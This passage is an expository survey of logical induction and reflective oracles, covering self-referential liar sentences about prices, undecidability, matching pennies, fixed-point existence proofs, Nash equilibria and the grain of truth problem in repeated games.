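In the remaining case, a program never halts, but the axioms can't prove this. The price of "it halts" stays above 0 even in the limit, as does the price of every sentence the axioms don't refute. If such a price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1, but its shares could be worth any amount if the sentence were true.

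If none of the programs in the series halts, the price on day n of "program n halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0 for any computable function f, no matter how fast f grows. An agent that has to act by a deadline may need to know only that a program is unlikely to halt before then.

This is consistent with the undecidability of the halting problem because a logical inductor doesn't give a definite answer for each program, and the theorems allow it to assign bad probabilities any finite number of times.

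Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using logical induction on an opponent's program. An agent searching for a proof that the opponent will cooperate may not find one in time, but logical induction gives it a probability of cooperation while it searches. However, the opponent's move may depend on that probability.

### A liar sentence about its own price

A technique much like quining produces, for each n, a sentence that says:

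> The price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents.

A liar program can also be written to contradict the market's prediction of its output. It computes the market's price on day n for the sentence "this program outputs 1", then outputs 1 if the price is below 80 cents and 0 otherwise. The program halts because the algorithm's price for day n does not depend on the program's output. The prediction is therefore not circular, but the algorithm must still choose a price that remains reasonable given how the program responds to it.

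The table shows what happens at various prices.

| Price on day n | Sentence | Who gains on each share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | True | The buyer gains 40 cents |
| 79.99 cents | True | The buyer gains 20.01 cents |
| 80 cents | False | The seller gains 80 cents |
| 90 cents | False | The seller gains 90 cents |

If the price were 79 cents or less on infinitely many of these days, a trader could buy on those days and win every time. If it were 81 cents or more infinitely often, a trader could sell on those days and win every time. The same is true for any margin, however small, so the price must approach 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for every rational threshold p strictly between 0 and 1.

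Whether the sentence is true depends on the exact price on day n. The algorithm might set the price at 79.99999 cents, making the sentence true, or at 80.00001 cents, making it false. A trader that bought at the first price and sold at the second would win every time, but its strategy would have to jump at 80 cents. A continuous strategy can change steeply near 80 cents, and even more steeply on later days, but the prices come so close to 80 cents that no trader can exploit the difference.

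When the price is near 80 cents, a buyer gains about 20 cents if the sentence is true and loses about 80 cents if it is false. Buying therefore breaks even if 80% of the sentences are true. The proportion of true sentences so far comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again, and if it settles, it settles at 80%. After day n, anyone who can run the algorithm can check the price and learn whether sentence n is true. The sentence's later prices then go to $0 or $1.

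*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) compares this to being questioned by a friend who has a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become sure the claim is true, your probability is above 80%, which makes it false, and if you become sure it is false, your probability is below 80%, which makes it true. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will show.

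A slightly more precise assumption about the price can greatly change the probability that a logical inductor gives the sentence. If the inductor assumes that the price on a future day will be 80 cents or more, it gives the sentence a probability near 0, because the sentence is then false. If it assumes only that the price will be extremely close to 80 cents, the probability stays around 80%.

A logical inductor is still not a universal predictor. The sentence is either true or false, so its correct price is always $1 or $0, but its price on day n is far from both. The diagonal argument rules out a method that always gives the right answer, but it allows probabilities that no efficient trader can exploit.

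### No useful limit on time

These theorems all describe what happens eventually. If we replace a logical inductor's prices on the first billion days with 0, the result is still a logical inductor. The definition therefore guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day, so an agent that has to act on day 1,000 can't conclude from the theorems that its prices are any good.

There is also no general way to compute how long to wait. Suppose that a program could calculate, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence was a theorem. We could then find out whether any sentence was a theorem by doing two things at once:

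- searching for a proof of the sentence
- checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price is still too low after the calculated day.

If the sentence is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, its price approaches a limit below $1, so for some margin the price after the calculated day will be too low for a theorem. One of these two checks always gives an answer. The method would therefore solve the halting problem when applied to sentences of the form "this program halts", so no program can calculate these waiting times.

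The prices are therefore limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that converge to the final value. But there is no general way to tell when the guesses are close, which rules out a single formula for every sentence. This leaves open how fast the prices can improve for restricted kinds of sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues suggest studying the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence.

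The algorithm is far too slow to use, since it tries one set of prices after another and adds more traders every day. "Logical Induction" calls the algorithm's running time "abysmal". The algorithm also has no procedure for choosing which sentence to work on next, so a player who wants to know only what the opponent will do has to wait while it prices many other sentences.

A further problem arises when an agent uses the prices to choose its own action. It may estimate its chance of winning if it plays heads by the natural method, which is to divide the price of "I play heads and win" by the price of "I play heads". If the agent is going to play tails, both prices approach 0, and no theorem guarantees that their ratio is sensible. At an early stage, the first price might be 12 cents and the second 1 cent, which would make the probability of winning 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues cap such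 ratios at 100%, but the cap doesn't make the estimate a good one.

### Being unsure is different from acting at random

Suppose A and B play one round of matching pennies every day, with A trying to match B's move. A uses a logical inductor to predict B, and B has enough time to run the same algorithm.

```
program A, on day n                  program B, on day n
x = today's price of                 x = today's price of
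    "B plays heads on day n"             "B plays heads on day n"
if x is 1/2 or more, play heads      if x is 1/2 or more, play tails
otherwise, play tails                otherwise, play heads
```

Both programs finish every day, and A always loses. If the price is 50 cents or more, A plays heads and B plays tails. If it is lower, A plays tails and B plays heads.

The sentence "B plays heads on day n" is true exactly when its price on day n is below 50 cents. This is the liar sentence with a threshold of ½, so the price approaches 50 cents. A never wins a round, even though its probabilities seem reasonable. No polynomial-time trader can exploit them, and the fraction of days on which B plays heads keeps returning to about half.

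"A loses on day n" is a theorem for every n, so its market price approaches $1. This is consistent, because two moves that are always opposite can each be heads half the time. The prediction doesn't help A, because if A reversed its rule, B could read the new code and reverse its own.

A's probability of ½ expresses its uncertainty about B, but it doesn't make A play a mixed strategy. When heads and tails look equally good, A still chooses by a deterministic rule, so B can compute the exact probability and work out A's move. If A instead flipped a fair coin that B couldn't see or predict, it would win half the rounds on average, whatever B did.

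A deterministic rule can be good enough against an opponent that can compute less. If B didn't have time to compute the price, it would have to guess which side of 50 cents the price was on. A could also base its move on a digit of pi that it had time to compute and B didn't. Whether A needs a real coin therefore depends on how much B can compute.

Garrabrant and colleagues mention that a logical inductor could have a source of randomness, for example by adding one random bit to the market each day, but they don't develop the idea. In the game above, a bit that B could read before moving would not help A. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest a version in which traders never see the prices. Instead, a trader would receive a random verdict on a sentence, "true" with a probability equal to the sentence's price and "false" otherwise. Reflective oracles similarly may answer at random when a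 probability exactly equals the threshold in a program's query.

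## Reflective oracles: random answers where no fixed answer is consistent

In the daily game of matching pennies, A needed a coin that B couldn't see. A reflective oracle provides such coins through its random answers to some questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the same oracle. Like a halting oracle, it is an imagined device that no program can replace.

### The question and the conditions on the answer

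Fallenstein and colleagues consider programs that can flip coins, with any rational probability of heads, and can put questions to an oracle. According to *probabilistic oracle machines and nash equilibria*, an online post about a draft of their paper, Christiano had suggested this form of oracle in a comment. Each query is a pair (M, p), where M is a program and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. It asks:

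> Does M output 1 with probability above p?

Suppose for now that M is certain to halt and to output either 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every such query:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle always answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the oracle always answers no.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of a yes. Both answers are then correct, because Fallenstein and colleagues take yes to mean "at least p" and no to mean "at most p". The oracle draws each answer separately, even if one program makes the same query twice.

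M may itself use the oracle, so its probability of outputting 1 can depend on the oracle's answers. The conditions therefore define when a set of answers is consistent but don't give a method for finding one.

A liar program for this oracle asks about itself and does the opposite:

```
program L
line 1   x = oracle's answer to (L, 1/2)
line 2   if x is yes, output 0; otherwise, output 1
```

The table tries out several ways of answering.

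| How often the oracle answers yes to (L, ½) | How often L outputs 1 | What the conditions require |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | Always no |
| Never | Always | Always yes |
| 70% of the time | 30% of the time | Always no |
| Half the time | Half the time | Any answer |

Only the last row is consistent. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were anything other than ½, the oracle would have to give a definite answer, and L would do the opposite. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question yes with probability ½.

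The oracle gives correct information about L's probability of outputting 1, and L cannot make that information false. The oracle does not predict what L will output on a particular run.

A halting oracle always gives definite answers, so it can't avoid contradiction by answering randomly. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes a similar difficulty for forecasters. If an oracle gives only definite answers, the best forecaster of the programs that use it needs a more powerful oracle. With a reflective oracle, the best forecaster can be one of those programs.

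### Why a sharper question does not help

If L asks about a threshold of 0.8 instead of ½, the only consistent result is that L outputs 1 exactly 80% of the time and the oracle answers yes 20% of the time. The logical inductor's prices for the similar liar sentences also approached 80 cents, but each of those sentences was definitely true or definitely false, whereas L's output is random.

L could also try to detect that its probability of outputting 1 is near ½ and then output a fixed answer. Suppose it asks whether that probability is above 0.4 and whether it is above 0.6. If both answers are no, it outputs 1, and if both are yes, it outputs 0. If the answers place the probability between 0.4 and 0.6, it outputs 1, but then the probability would be 1, which is outside that range.

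A probability strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 is now inconsistent, but 0.6 is consistent. At 0.6, the oracle always answers yes to the lower question and may answer the upper one at random. If it answers yes to the upper one 40% of the time, the program outputs 0 in those cases and 1 in the other 60%. The consistent probability equals the upper threshold however narrow the gap is, so with thresholds of 0.499 and 0.501, the program would output 1 with probability 0.501.

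Another attempt is to query the oracle twice with the same question. The oracle gives a definite answer unless the probability is exactly at the threshold, so two different answers to (L, ½) would mean that L's probability of outputting 1 is exactly ½. Suppose L makes this query twice, outputs the opposite if the answers agree, and outputs 1 if they differ. It outputs 0 only after two yeses, so if each answer is yes with probability a, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − a<sup>2</sup>. This equals ½ if a is about 0.707. The answers will sometimes differ, but this causes no contradiction because the calculation already includes L's output in that case.

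Asking more questions would not let a program contradict the oracle either. Suppose a program L asks (L, ½) a thousand times, outputs 1 if every answer is no, and outputs 0 if every answer is yes. Whatever L does after mixed answers, its probability of outputting 1 changes continuously from 1 to 0 as a, the probability that the oracle answers yes, rises from 0 to 1, so it must equal ½ for some value of a.

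Wyeth and colleagues explain that a program can still estimate a probability to any desired precision by binary search. It first queries the oracle about ½, then about ¼ or ¾ depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries leave an interval of width 1/1,024. If the true value is ½, the first answer is random, but the search converges on ½ either way, from above after a yes and from below after a no. A program that kept searching until it had determined the exact value might never halt.

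### Rings of programs with an oracle

In the rings of copiers and reversers, each program can now query the oracle about whether the next program outputs 1 with probability above ½, instead of simulating it. A copier outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and a reverser does the opposite.

Suppose some program in the ring outputs 1 with a probability other than ½. The program that queries the oracle about it gets a definite answer, so its own output is definite. The program before that one also gets a definite answer, and so on around the ring. So every output in the ring is definite, which is consistent only if the number of reversals is even.

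The remaining possibility is that every program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½. This is always consistent, because the oracle may then answer yes to each question with probability ½, and a program that copies or reverses such an answer outputs 1 with probability ½. So a ring with an odd number of reversals has exactly one solution, and a ring with an even number has exactly three. The table shows the probability that each program outputs 1 in two rings where P2 reverses P3 and P3 reverses P1.

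| What P1 does | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies P2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies P2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies P2 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Reverses P2 | ½ | ½ | ½ |

In matching pennies, one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to differ, so both must play heads half the time. B can learn A's probability of playing heads from the oracle, but not the particular answer that A received. The oracle draws the two answers independently, so each player wins half the time.

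Two copiers in the prisoner's dilemma have three solutions: both always cooperate, both always defect, or each cooperates half the time. In the third case, the four combinations of moves are equally likely, so both cooperate only a quarter of the time. Each averages 1.5 points, halfway between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The third solution is also unstable. If A's probability of cooperating were 51%, the oracle would always answer yes about A, so B would always cooperate, and then A would too.

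### Why a reflective oracle exists

In these examples, a few equations determine the answers. A reflective oracle must satisfy the conditions for all programs at once, and any program may query the oracle about any other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists by showing that a rule for updating two infinite tables has a fixed point.

The first table lists the probability that the oracle answers yes to each query. The second lists a number for each program, meant to be its probability of outputting 1. A program partway through a run, with some contents already on its tape, counts as a separate program with its own entry.

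The update rule replaces each entry in the second table by looking one step ahead.

| What program M does next | New entry for M |
|---|---|
| Takes an ordinary step and becomes N | The old entry for N |
| Flips a coin and becomes N or N′ | The average of their old entries, weighted by the coin's probabilities |
| Asks the oracle and becomes N or N′ | The average of their old entries, weighted by the old probabilities of yes and no |
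| Outputs 1 | 1 |
| Outputs 0 | 0 |

In the first table, the new entry for (M, p) is 1 if the old entry for M is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the old entry equals p, the new entry can be any number from 0 to 1, so a pair of tables often has many possible updates. A fixed point is a pair that is one of its own possible updates.

At a fixed point, the entry for M is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within any given number of steps, and 1 minus the entry is at least the probability that M outputs 0 within that number of steps. If M is certain to halt with one of these outputs, the entry must equal M's true probability of outputting 1. The first table then meets the conditions for a reflective oracle.

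Brouwer's theorem, which the construction of a logical inductor uses, needs a continuous rule with a single result. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem allows a rule that gives a set of results, if the following hold:

- The space of possible inputs is convex and compact. Convex means that any weighted average of two points in the space is also in it.
- The set of results for each input is non-empty, closed and convex.
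- If a series of inputs approaches a limit, and a series of results for those inputs approaches a limit too, the second limit is a possible result for the first.

The tables have infinitely many entries, so the proof needs a version of the fixed-point theorem that Ky Fan published in 1952, which covers certain infinite-dimensional spaces. The space of tables is convex because averaging two tables gives another table with entries from 0 to 1. It is compact because each entry lies in the closed interval from 0 to 1, and a theorem of topology shows that even an infinite product of such intervals is compact.

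The last two requirements show why the oracle has to randomise at the threshold. Suppose the entries for M are 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on. The updated answer to (M, ½) is always 1, so 1 must be a possible result when the entry is exactly ½. If the entries approach ½ from below, the updated answer is always 0, so 0 must be possible too. The set of results must be convex, so it also contains every number between 0 and 1.

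A graph for the liar program L shows this. The horizontal axis is the probability on which the oracle bases its answer, and the vertical axis is the resulting probability that L outputs 1. The graph has height 1 to the left of ½ and height 0 to the right. A probability is consistent where the graph meets the diagonal, because the two probabilities are equal there. With only definite answers, the graph jumps over the diagonal at ½. Random answers fill the jump with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal at height ½. Logical induction avoids such jumps by requiring traders to have continuous strategies, whereas a reflective oracle allows programs to respond abruptly and randomises its own answers.

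### Finding the answers for finitely many programs

The proof shows that an oracle exists but not how to find its answers. Fallenstein and colleagues also give a method that finds the answers to a finite set of queries by turning the queries into a game. The programs in those queries must make only queries that are also in the set, and there must be a limit B on how many queries each program can make in one run.

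Each query gets a main player that plays yes or no, and the oracle answers yes with the same probability that this player plays yes. For the query (M, p), the main player earns p for playing no. For playing yes, it earns on average the probability that M outputs 1. In a Nash equilibrium, it therefore always plays yes if that probability is above p, always plays no if it is below p, and may mix if they are equal. A reflective oracle must meet the same conditions.

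The answers M receives during its run come from other players, called copy players. A program that asks several questions needs several copy players because the oracle draws each answer separately. Each copy player has an auxiliary player that keeps the copy's probabilities equal to the main player's. The liar program L asks one question, so its game has three players.

| Player | What it earns |
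|---|---|
| Main | For playing no, ½; for playing yes, 1 if the copy plays no and 0 if the copy plays yes |
| Copy | 1 if it plays the same as the auxiliary player, otherwise 0 |
| Auxiliary | 1 if it plays the same as the main player and the copy does not, otherwise 0 |

The main player and the copy must play yes with the same probability x. If the copy played yes more often, "main no, copy yes" would be more likely than "main yes, copy no", so the auxiliary player would always play no. The copy would then do best by always playing no too, which is a contradiction. The same argument with yes and no swapped shows that the copy cannot play yes less often.

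The main player therefore expects 1 − x from yes and ½ from no. If x were below ½, it would always play yes, and if x were above ½, it would always play no. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so x is ½, as before.

For n queries, the game needs n(2B + 1) players, so the version of L that makes its query twice needs five. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and any algorithm that finds one also finds the oracle's answers. Taylor had suggested in an early online comment that the problem is computable for finitely many programs that always halt, by combining exhaustive search with solving polynomial equations.

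### Programs that may never halt

Many programs have some chance of running forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and never halts with probability 0.2. The oracle still has to answer questions about M, so the definition requires each program to have a cutoff q that is at least the probability that the program outputs 1 and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0. For M, q can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle always answers yes if p is below q and no if p is above q, and it may randomise if they are equal.

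In effect, the oracle divides the missing probability of 0.2 between the two outputs. If q is 0.35, other programs can treat M as if it output 1 with probability 0.35 and 0 with probability 0.65. If a program is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, no probability is missing, and q is its probability of outputting 1. The existence proof covers the general case because the entry for M at a fixed point always lies in the required range.

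Leike and colleagues use a looser definition, which lets the oracle answer at random for any p from 0.3 to 0.5 in this example. A binary search can then end at different values on different runs. With a single cutoff, every search approaches the same value. Wyeth and colleagues prefer the single cutoff, partly because it extends more easily to programs with more than two outputs.

A program that never halts can have any cutoff from 0 to 1. For example, if A and B try to simulate each other and run forever, a third program can still ask the oracle about A and get an answer, but the answer won't reveal that A never halts.

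*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) criticises this feature. A forecaster like Solomonoff's can start by giving more weight to simpler programs. If the oracle fills in predictions for programs that get stuck, its arbitrary choices affect the forecasts in a way unrelated to simplicity. The paper proposes another oracle, which answers queries only about one particular forecaster's predictions and in which runs that never halt contribute nothing. But programs can query this oracle only a limited number of times, whereas a reflective oracle has no such limit.

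### No program can compute the answers

A program that could compute the oracle's probability of answering yes, even roughly, would allow a more dangerous liar:

```
program L2
line 1   x = probability that the oracle answers yes to (L2, 1/2),
             computed to within 1/3
line 2   if x is above 1/2, output 0; otherwise, output 1
```

L2 always halts and uses no randomness, so it always outputs 0 or always outputs 1. The oracle must therefore always answer yes or always answer no, and an estimate with an error of up to ⅓ is accurate enough to tell which. But L2 outputs 0 if the oracle always answers yes and 1 if it always answers no. Both cases violate the conditions, so no program can compute a reflective oracle's answers to this accuracy.

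L receives only a random answer, while L2 would have the probability behind that answer and could respond deterministically. The game method for finite sets does not make L2 possible, because finding the oracle's answer about L2 would require working out what L2 does, and L2 would start by running the method. L2 would never halt, so the method would not apply to it.

Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are nevertheless limit-computable. Their algorithm puts all queries in a list and works in stages:

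1. At stage k, it has provisional probabilities for the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2<sup>−k</sup>.
2. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps using these probabilities. It treats a run as unfinished if the run takes longer or asks a question further down the list.
3. It checks whether the outputs so far already violate the conditions. For example, if a program has already output 1 with probability above p, the answer to that query must be yes.
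4. If the probabilities pass, it adds the next query and adjusts each earlier probability by at most 2<sup>−k−1</sup>. If no such extension passes, it goes back and tries another choice at an earlier stage.

Rounding the answers of a true reflective oracle gives probabilities that pass at every stage. The existence theorem guarantees that such an oracle exists, so the search can always continue along some path. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the algorithm goes back to it only finitely many times. The provisional probabilities therefore eventually settle on a path that converges to a reflective oracle. There is no general way to tell when this has happened, because a choice that has passed a billion stages may still fail at the next one.

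Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to programs with any finite number of outputs, such as rock, paper and scissors. The oracle then has a cutoff for each output, and the cutoffs must add up to 1. The algorithm needs extra checks at each stage to ensure that they add up to 1 in the limit.

These limit-computable oracles cannot serve as halting oracles. Suppose a program with such an oracle could decide halting by giving the correct answer with probability above ½. Another program could then decide halting with certainty by querying the reflective oracle for the more likely answer. It could also determine when the search algorithm's guesses would no longer change by more than a small amount, by checking whether a search for such a change would ever halt. It could therefore compute the oracle's answers closely enough to run L2, which is impossible.

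Other reflective oracles are more powerful. Wyeth and colleagues point out that if a program never halts on any input, an oracle can give it any cutoff on each input. Some oracle therefore gives this program a cutoff of 1 when the input is the code of a program that halts, and 0 when the input is the code of a program that doesn't. Querying this oracle about the program that never halts would then decide whether any given program halts. Cutoffs can also encode sequences that no program can approach even in the limit, so not all reflective oracles are limit-computable.

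### Several oracles and no rule for choosing

Reflective oracles can also differ in their answers about programs that always halt. When two copiers play the prisoner's dilemma, both cooperate under one oracle, both defect under another, and each cooperates half the time under a third.

A stronger form of the existence theorem shows that each of these oracles exists. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for any set of queries, we can keep an oracle's answers to queries outside the set and find answers to those inside it so that the latter meet the conditions. We can therefore start with any solution for the two copiers and apply the theorem to every other query. The copiers ask only about each other, so the new answers do not affect them.

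Both copiers use the same oracle, so they agree on which solution they are in. Mutual cooperation is the best of the three solutions for both players, but the definition of a reflective oracle does not favour it. The limit-computable oracle depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the queries and tries the options, which has nothing to do with the players' interests.

Public forecasts raise the same problem. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, notes that economists had used Brouwer's theorem by 1954 to show that a forecast can remain correct after people react to it. Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer, so a forecast of either 10% or 90% might make itself true. By choosing one of them, the forecaster partly determines whether the company succeeds.

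Heitzig proposes that the forecaster report a set of probabilities instead. A reader may act on any part of the set. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result, and the forecaster reports the smallest such set. The Knaster-Tarski theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest one exists, so the forecaster has nothing to choose. The set may omit some single-probability forecasts that would make themselves true.

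This proposal does not directly settle what the copiers should do, because each needs a yes or no answer before it can move. A set containing probabilities both above and below ½ would not determine which answer to give.

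## How agents choose and learn with a reflective oracle

A reflective oracle answers questions about probabilities, but an agent has to choose an action. Fallenstein and colleagues show that an agent with two possible actions can find the better one with a single query.

Suppose an agent has a program for its world that takes one of the agent's actions and returns the result. The world may include chance events and other agents, so the result can vary from run to run. The agent also has a table that gives each result a utility from 0 to 1. To choose an action, it could try running the program many times for each one and comparing the average utilities. But if the world includes another agent that simulates the first in the same way, neither ever finishes.

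Instead, the agent asks the oracle about another program, E:

```
program E
line 1   x = utility of the result if the agent takes action 1
line 2   y = utility of the result if the agent takes action 0
line 3   output 1 with probability (x − y + 1)/2; otherwise, output 0

program A (the agent)
line 1   z = oracle's answer to (E, 1/2)
line 2   if z is yes, take action 1; otherwise, take action 0
```

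E outputs 1 with probability above ½ exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. For example, suppose action 0 yields $20 and action 1 yields $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2, or 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes action 0. If the two actions have the same expected utility, E outputs 1 exactly half the time. The oracle may then answer at random without lowering the agent's expected utility.

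E halts even if the world contains other agents of this type, because each of them makes one query and then acts. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and so on.

The agent could also use the oracle to estimate each action's expected utility by binary search. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this method can't handle ties, because the agent could never confirm in a finite number of steps that two utilities are exactly equal. With the query about E, the agent doesn't need to know whether there is a tie.

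### Where the odds in a mixed strategy come from

In matching pennies, let a be the probability that the first player plays heads and b the probability that the second does. The first player wins with probability b if it plays heads and 1 − b if it plays tails. With heads as action 1, its program E outputs 1 with probability (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2, which equals b. The same calculation for the second player gives 1 − a. So the first player plays heads if b is above ½, and the second plays heads if a is below ½. These two conditions form the ring with one reversal again, so both play heads half the time.

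The odds change if the payoffs are less symmetrical. If the first player still wins $1 when both play heads, but only 50 cents when both play tails, its E outputs 1 with probability 0.75b + 0.25.

- If a were above ½, the second player would always play tails. The first player's E would output 1 with probability 0.25, so the first player would always play tails too, and a would be 0.
- If a were below ½, the second player would always play heads. The first player's E would always output 1, so the first player would always play heads, and a would be 1.

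Both cases are contradictory, so a is ½. The first player can mix only if its own E outputs 1 exactly half the time, which requires b to be ⅓. The oracle therefore answers yes to the second player's query a third of the time.

Heads and tails are equally good for the second player, so its own payoffs give it no reason to choose these odds. But with any other odds, the first player would have a definite best move, and the second player would no longer be indifferent. A program that calculates its best action can therefore arrive at a mixed strategy without having the odds written into its code.

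Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that when every player chooses by this method, their probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets its conditions for the players' queries. This is because a Nash equilibrium and the oracle's conditions both allow a player to play an action only if no other action has a higher expected utility.

Every reflective oracle therefore leads the players to a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. To construct this oracle, we set the answers to the players' queries to the equilibrium probabilities, then use the stronger existence theorem to find consistent answers to all other queries.

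This answers the objection that classical game theory needs an explicit list of players, because the other players are ordinary parts of the world program. Leike and colleagues extend the result to computable games with many rounds, showing that there are limit-computable strategies that are each optimal given the others, even after moves the players never make.

### A game with several equilibria

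Suppose two friends have agreed to meet but can't contact each other to settle where. Each values meeting in the park at 1, meeting at the station at 0.5, and missing each other at 0. Both friends now have the payoffs that the first player had in the last example, with the park in place of heads. Each friend goes to the park if the other goes there with probability above ⅓, and to the station if that probability is below ⅓. The game has three equilibria.

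| | Probability that each goes to the park | Expected utility for each |
|---|---|---|
| Both go to the park | 1 | 1 |
| Both go to the station | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both mix | ⅓ | ⅓ |

The friends' programs and payoffs are the same in all three rows, so any difference in outcome must come from the oracle. With an oracle of the second kind, each friend asks which place is better and learns that it is the station, which is correct because the other friend is going there. Both would prefer to meet at the park, but neither can gain by going there alone. In the third case, they miss each other four times out of nine, and each does worse than if they always met at the station.

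### The grain of truth problem

The agents so far have had a program for their world that includes the other agents' code. An agent that doesn't know whom it faces has to learn from how the others play. The usual approach is Bayesian. The agent assigns an initial weight to each strategy an opponent might use, updates the weights after every round, and plays a best response to its current beliefs.

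In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that this can lead to equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. They assumed that each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move, and has beliefs with a grain of truth, meaning that the player assigns positive probability to what the other players really do. Under these assumptions, the players eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

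Even a tiny weight is enough. Suppose the opponent's true strategy is deterministic and starts with a weight of 1/1,000. Whenever the player gives the opponent's actual move a probability of ½ or less, updating at least doubles the weight of the true strategy. Because that weight never falls and can't exceed 1, it can double at most nine times, however long the game lasts.

If all players have beliefs about the same set of strategies, that set must contain their best responses to those beliefs, since those are the strategies they actually use. Finding such a set is difficult. Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed round, or forever, but defects permanently once the opponent has defected. The best response is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, then defect permanently. This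 strategy is also in the set, so the players have a grain of truth.

Adding tit-for-tat breaks this property. Tit-for-tat forgives a defection and a permanent defector never does, so a player unsure which of the two it faces might do best to cooperate again after a defection to find out. No strategy in the original set does this in the same circumstances. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that adding this new best response to the set may not help, because the addition changes the players' beliefs. Their best responses can then change too, and the new ones may again be missing. The set has to be a fixed point that already contains the best responses to beliefs about it.

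The set of all strategies contains every best response, but it is too large for a player to give each strategy positive weight. A player can give positive weight to every computable strategy, but the best responses are generally not computable. For the reason behind Putnam's argument, a player that could learn every computable strategy could not itself be computable. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, has the same problem. Its beliefs cover every environment that a program can generate, but no program can compute what AIXI does, so two AIXI agents are not guaranteed to have a grain of truth about each other.

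### Two impossibility theorems

Some theorems seemed to show that no rich set of strategies could have this property. John Nachbar's results, from 1997 and 2005, apply to repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others and a player would benefit from seeing the opponent's move first. Matching pennies is one such game. As Wyeth and colleagues state the result, no set of strategies can have all four of these properties:

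- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the set contains simple variations of its strategies, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- **Purity:** for some fixed ε above 0, every random strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart there, which only makes moves that the random one makes with probability above ε.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a strategy in the set that comes within ε of the best response.

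A diagonal argument shows the conflict in matching pennies. Let R be the first player's strategy and D its deterministic counterpart. By symmetry, the set also contains the strategy that always plays the opposite of D, and the second player might use it. The first player would then learn to predict the second player's moves, so it could win every round by also playing the opposite of D. But R makes the same move as D with probability above ε in every round, and loses whenever it does. R therefore falls short of the best response by more than ε.

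Dean Foster and Peyton Young published another negative result in 2001. They changed the players' payoffs by small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution. With probability 1, the players then fail to learn to predict each other and don't converge to a Nash equilibrium. A rational player in matching pennies mixes only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value, and the random changes almost never leave such a tie. So the players' moves are deterministic. If they could predict each other, whichever player was due to lose a round would change its move.

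### Strategies that use the oracle

Leike and colleagues found a set that works, which contains every strategy that a program with a given reflective oracle can compute. Such a program takes the moves so far as input and outputs the next move, possibly at random. Wyeth and colleagues later completed the proof that this set works for the repeated games that Kalai and Lehrer had studied.

Some of these programs may never halt, but the oracle fills in the missing probabilities, so every program in the full list defines a complete strategy. The resulting set of strategies includes all computable ones, whichever reflective oracle the players use.

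A player's best response stays inside the set for two reasons:

1. **A program with the oracle can compute the player's beliefs.** Suppose the first strategy on the list has a weight of ½, the second ¼, and so on. The program can find each strategy's probabilities by binary search and average them to any precision it needs.
2. **A program with the oracle can choose a best action given those beliefs.** Rewards in later rounds count for less, so the program can estimate the value of each action by looking a limited number of rounds ahead. It then makes the query about E, with these values in place of the utilities.

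Many Bayesian forecasters prefer weights that favour short programs. These weights are harder to use because they add up to less than 1 and a program can only approach them from below. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program that refers to itself by quining. To predict the next move, it queries the oracle for the probabilities the program itself gave to the earlier moves and uses them to rescale its estimate. The calculation isn't circular, because the program never queries the oracle about the move it is predicting.

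The other players therefore give positive weight to the best response. Leike notes in the doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that an agent of this kind has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because the set lacks the purity property. Consider a strategy that queries the oracle in round t about whether the tth program on the list is more likely to play heads, and then does the opposite. If a deterministic strategy is at position t on the list, the new strategy makes the opposite move in round t. So the new strategy has no deterministic counterpart. The new strategy is on the list too, and when it queries the oracle about itself, it plays heads with probability ½, like the liar program L.

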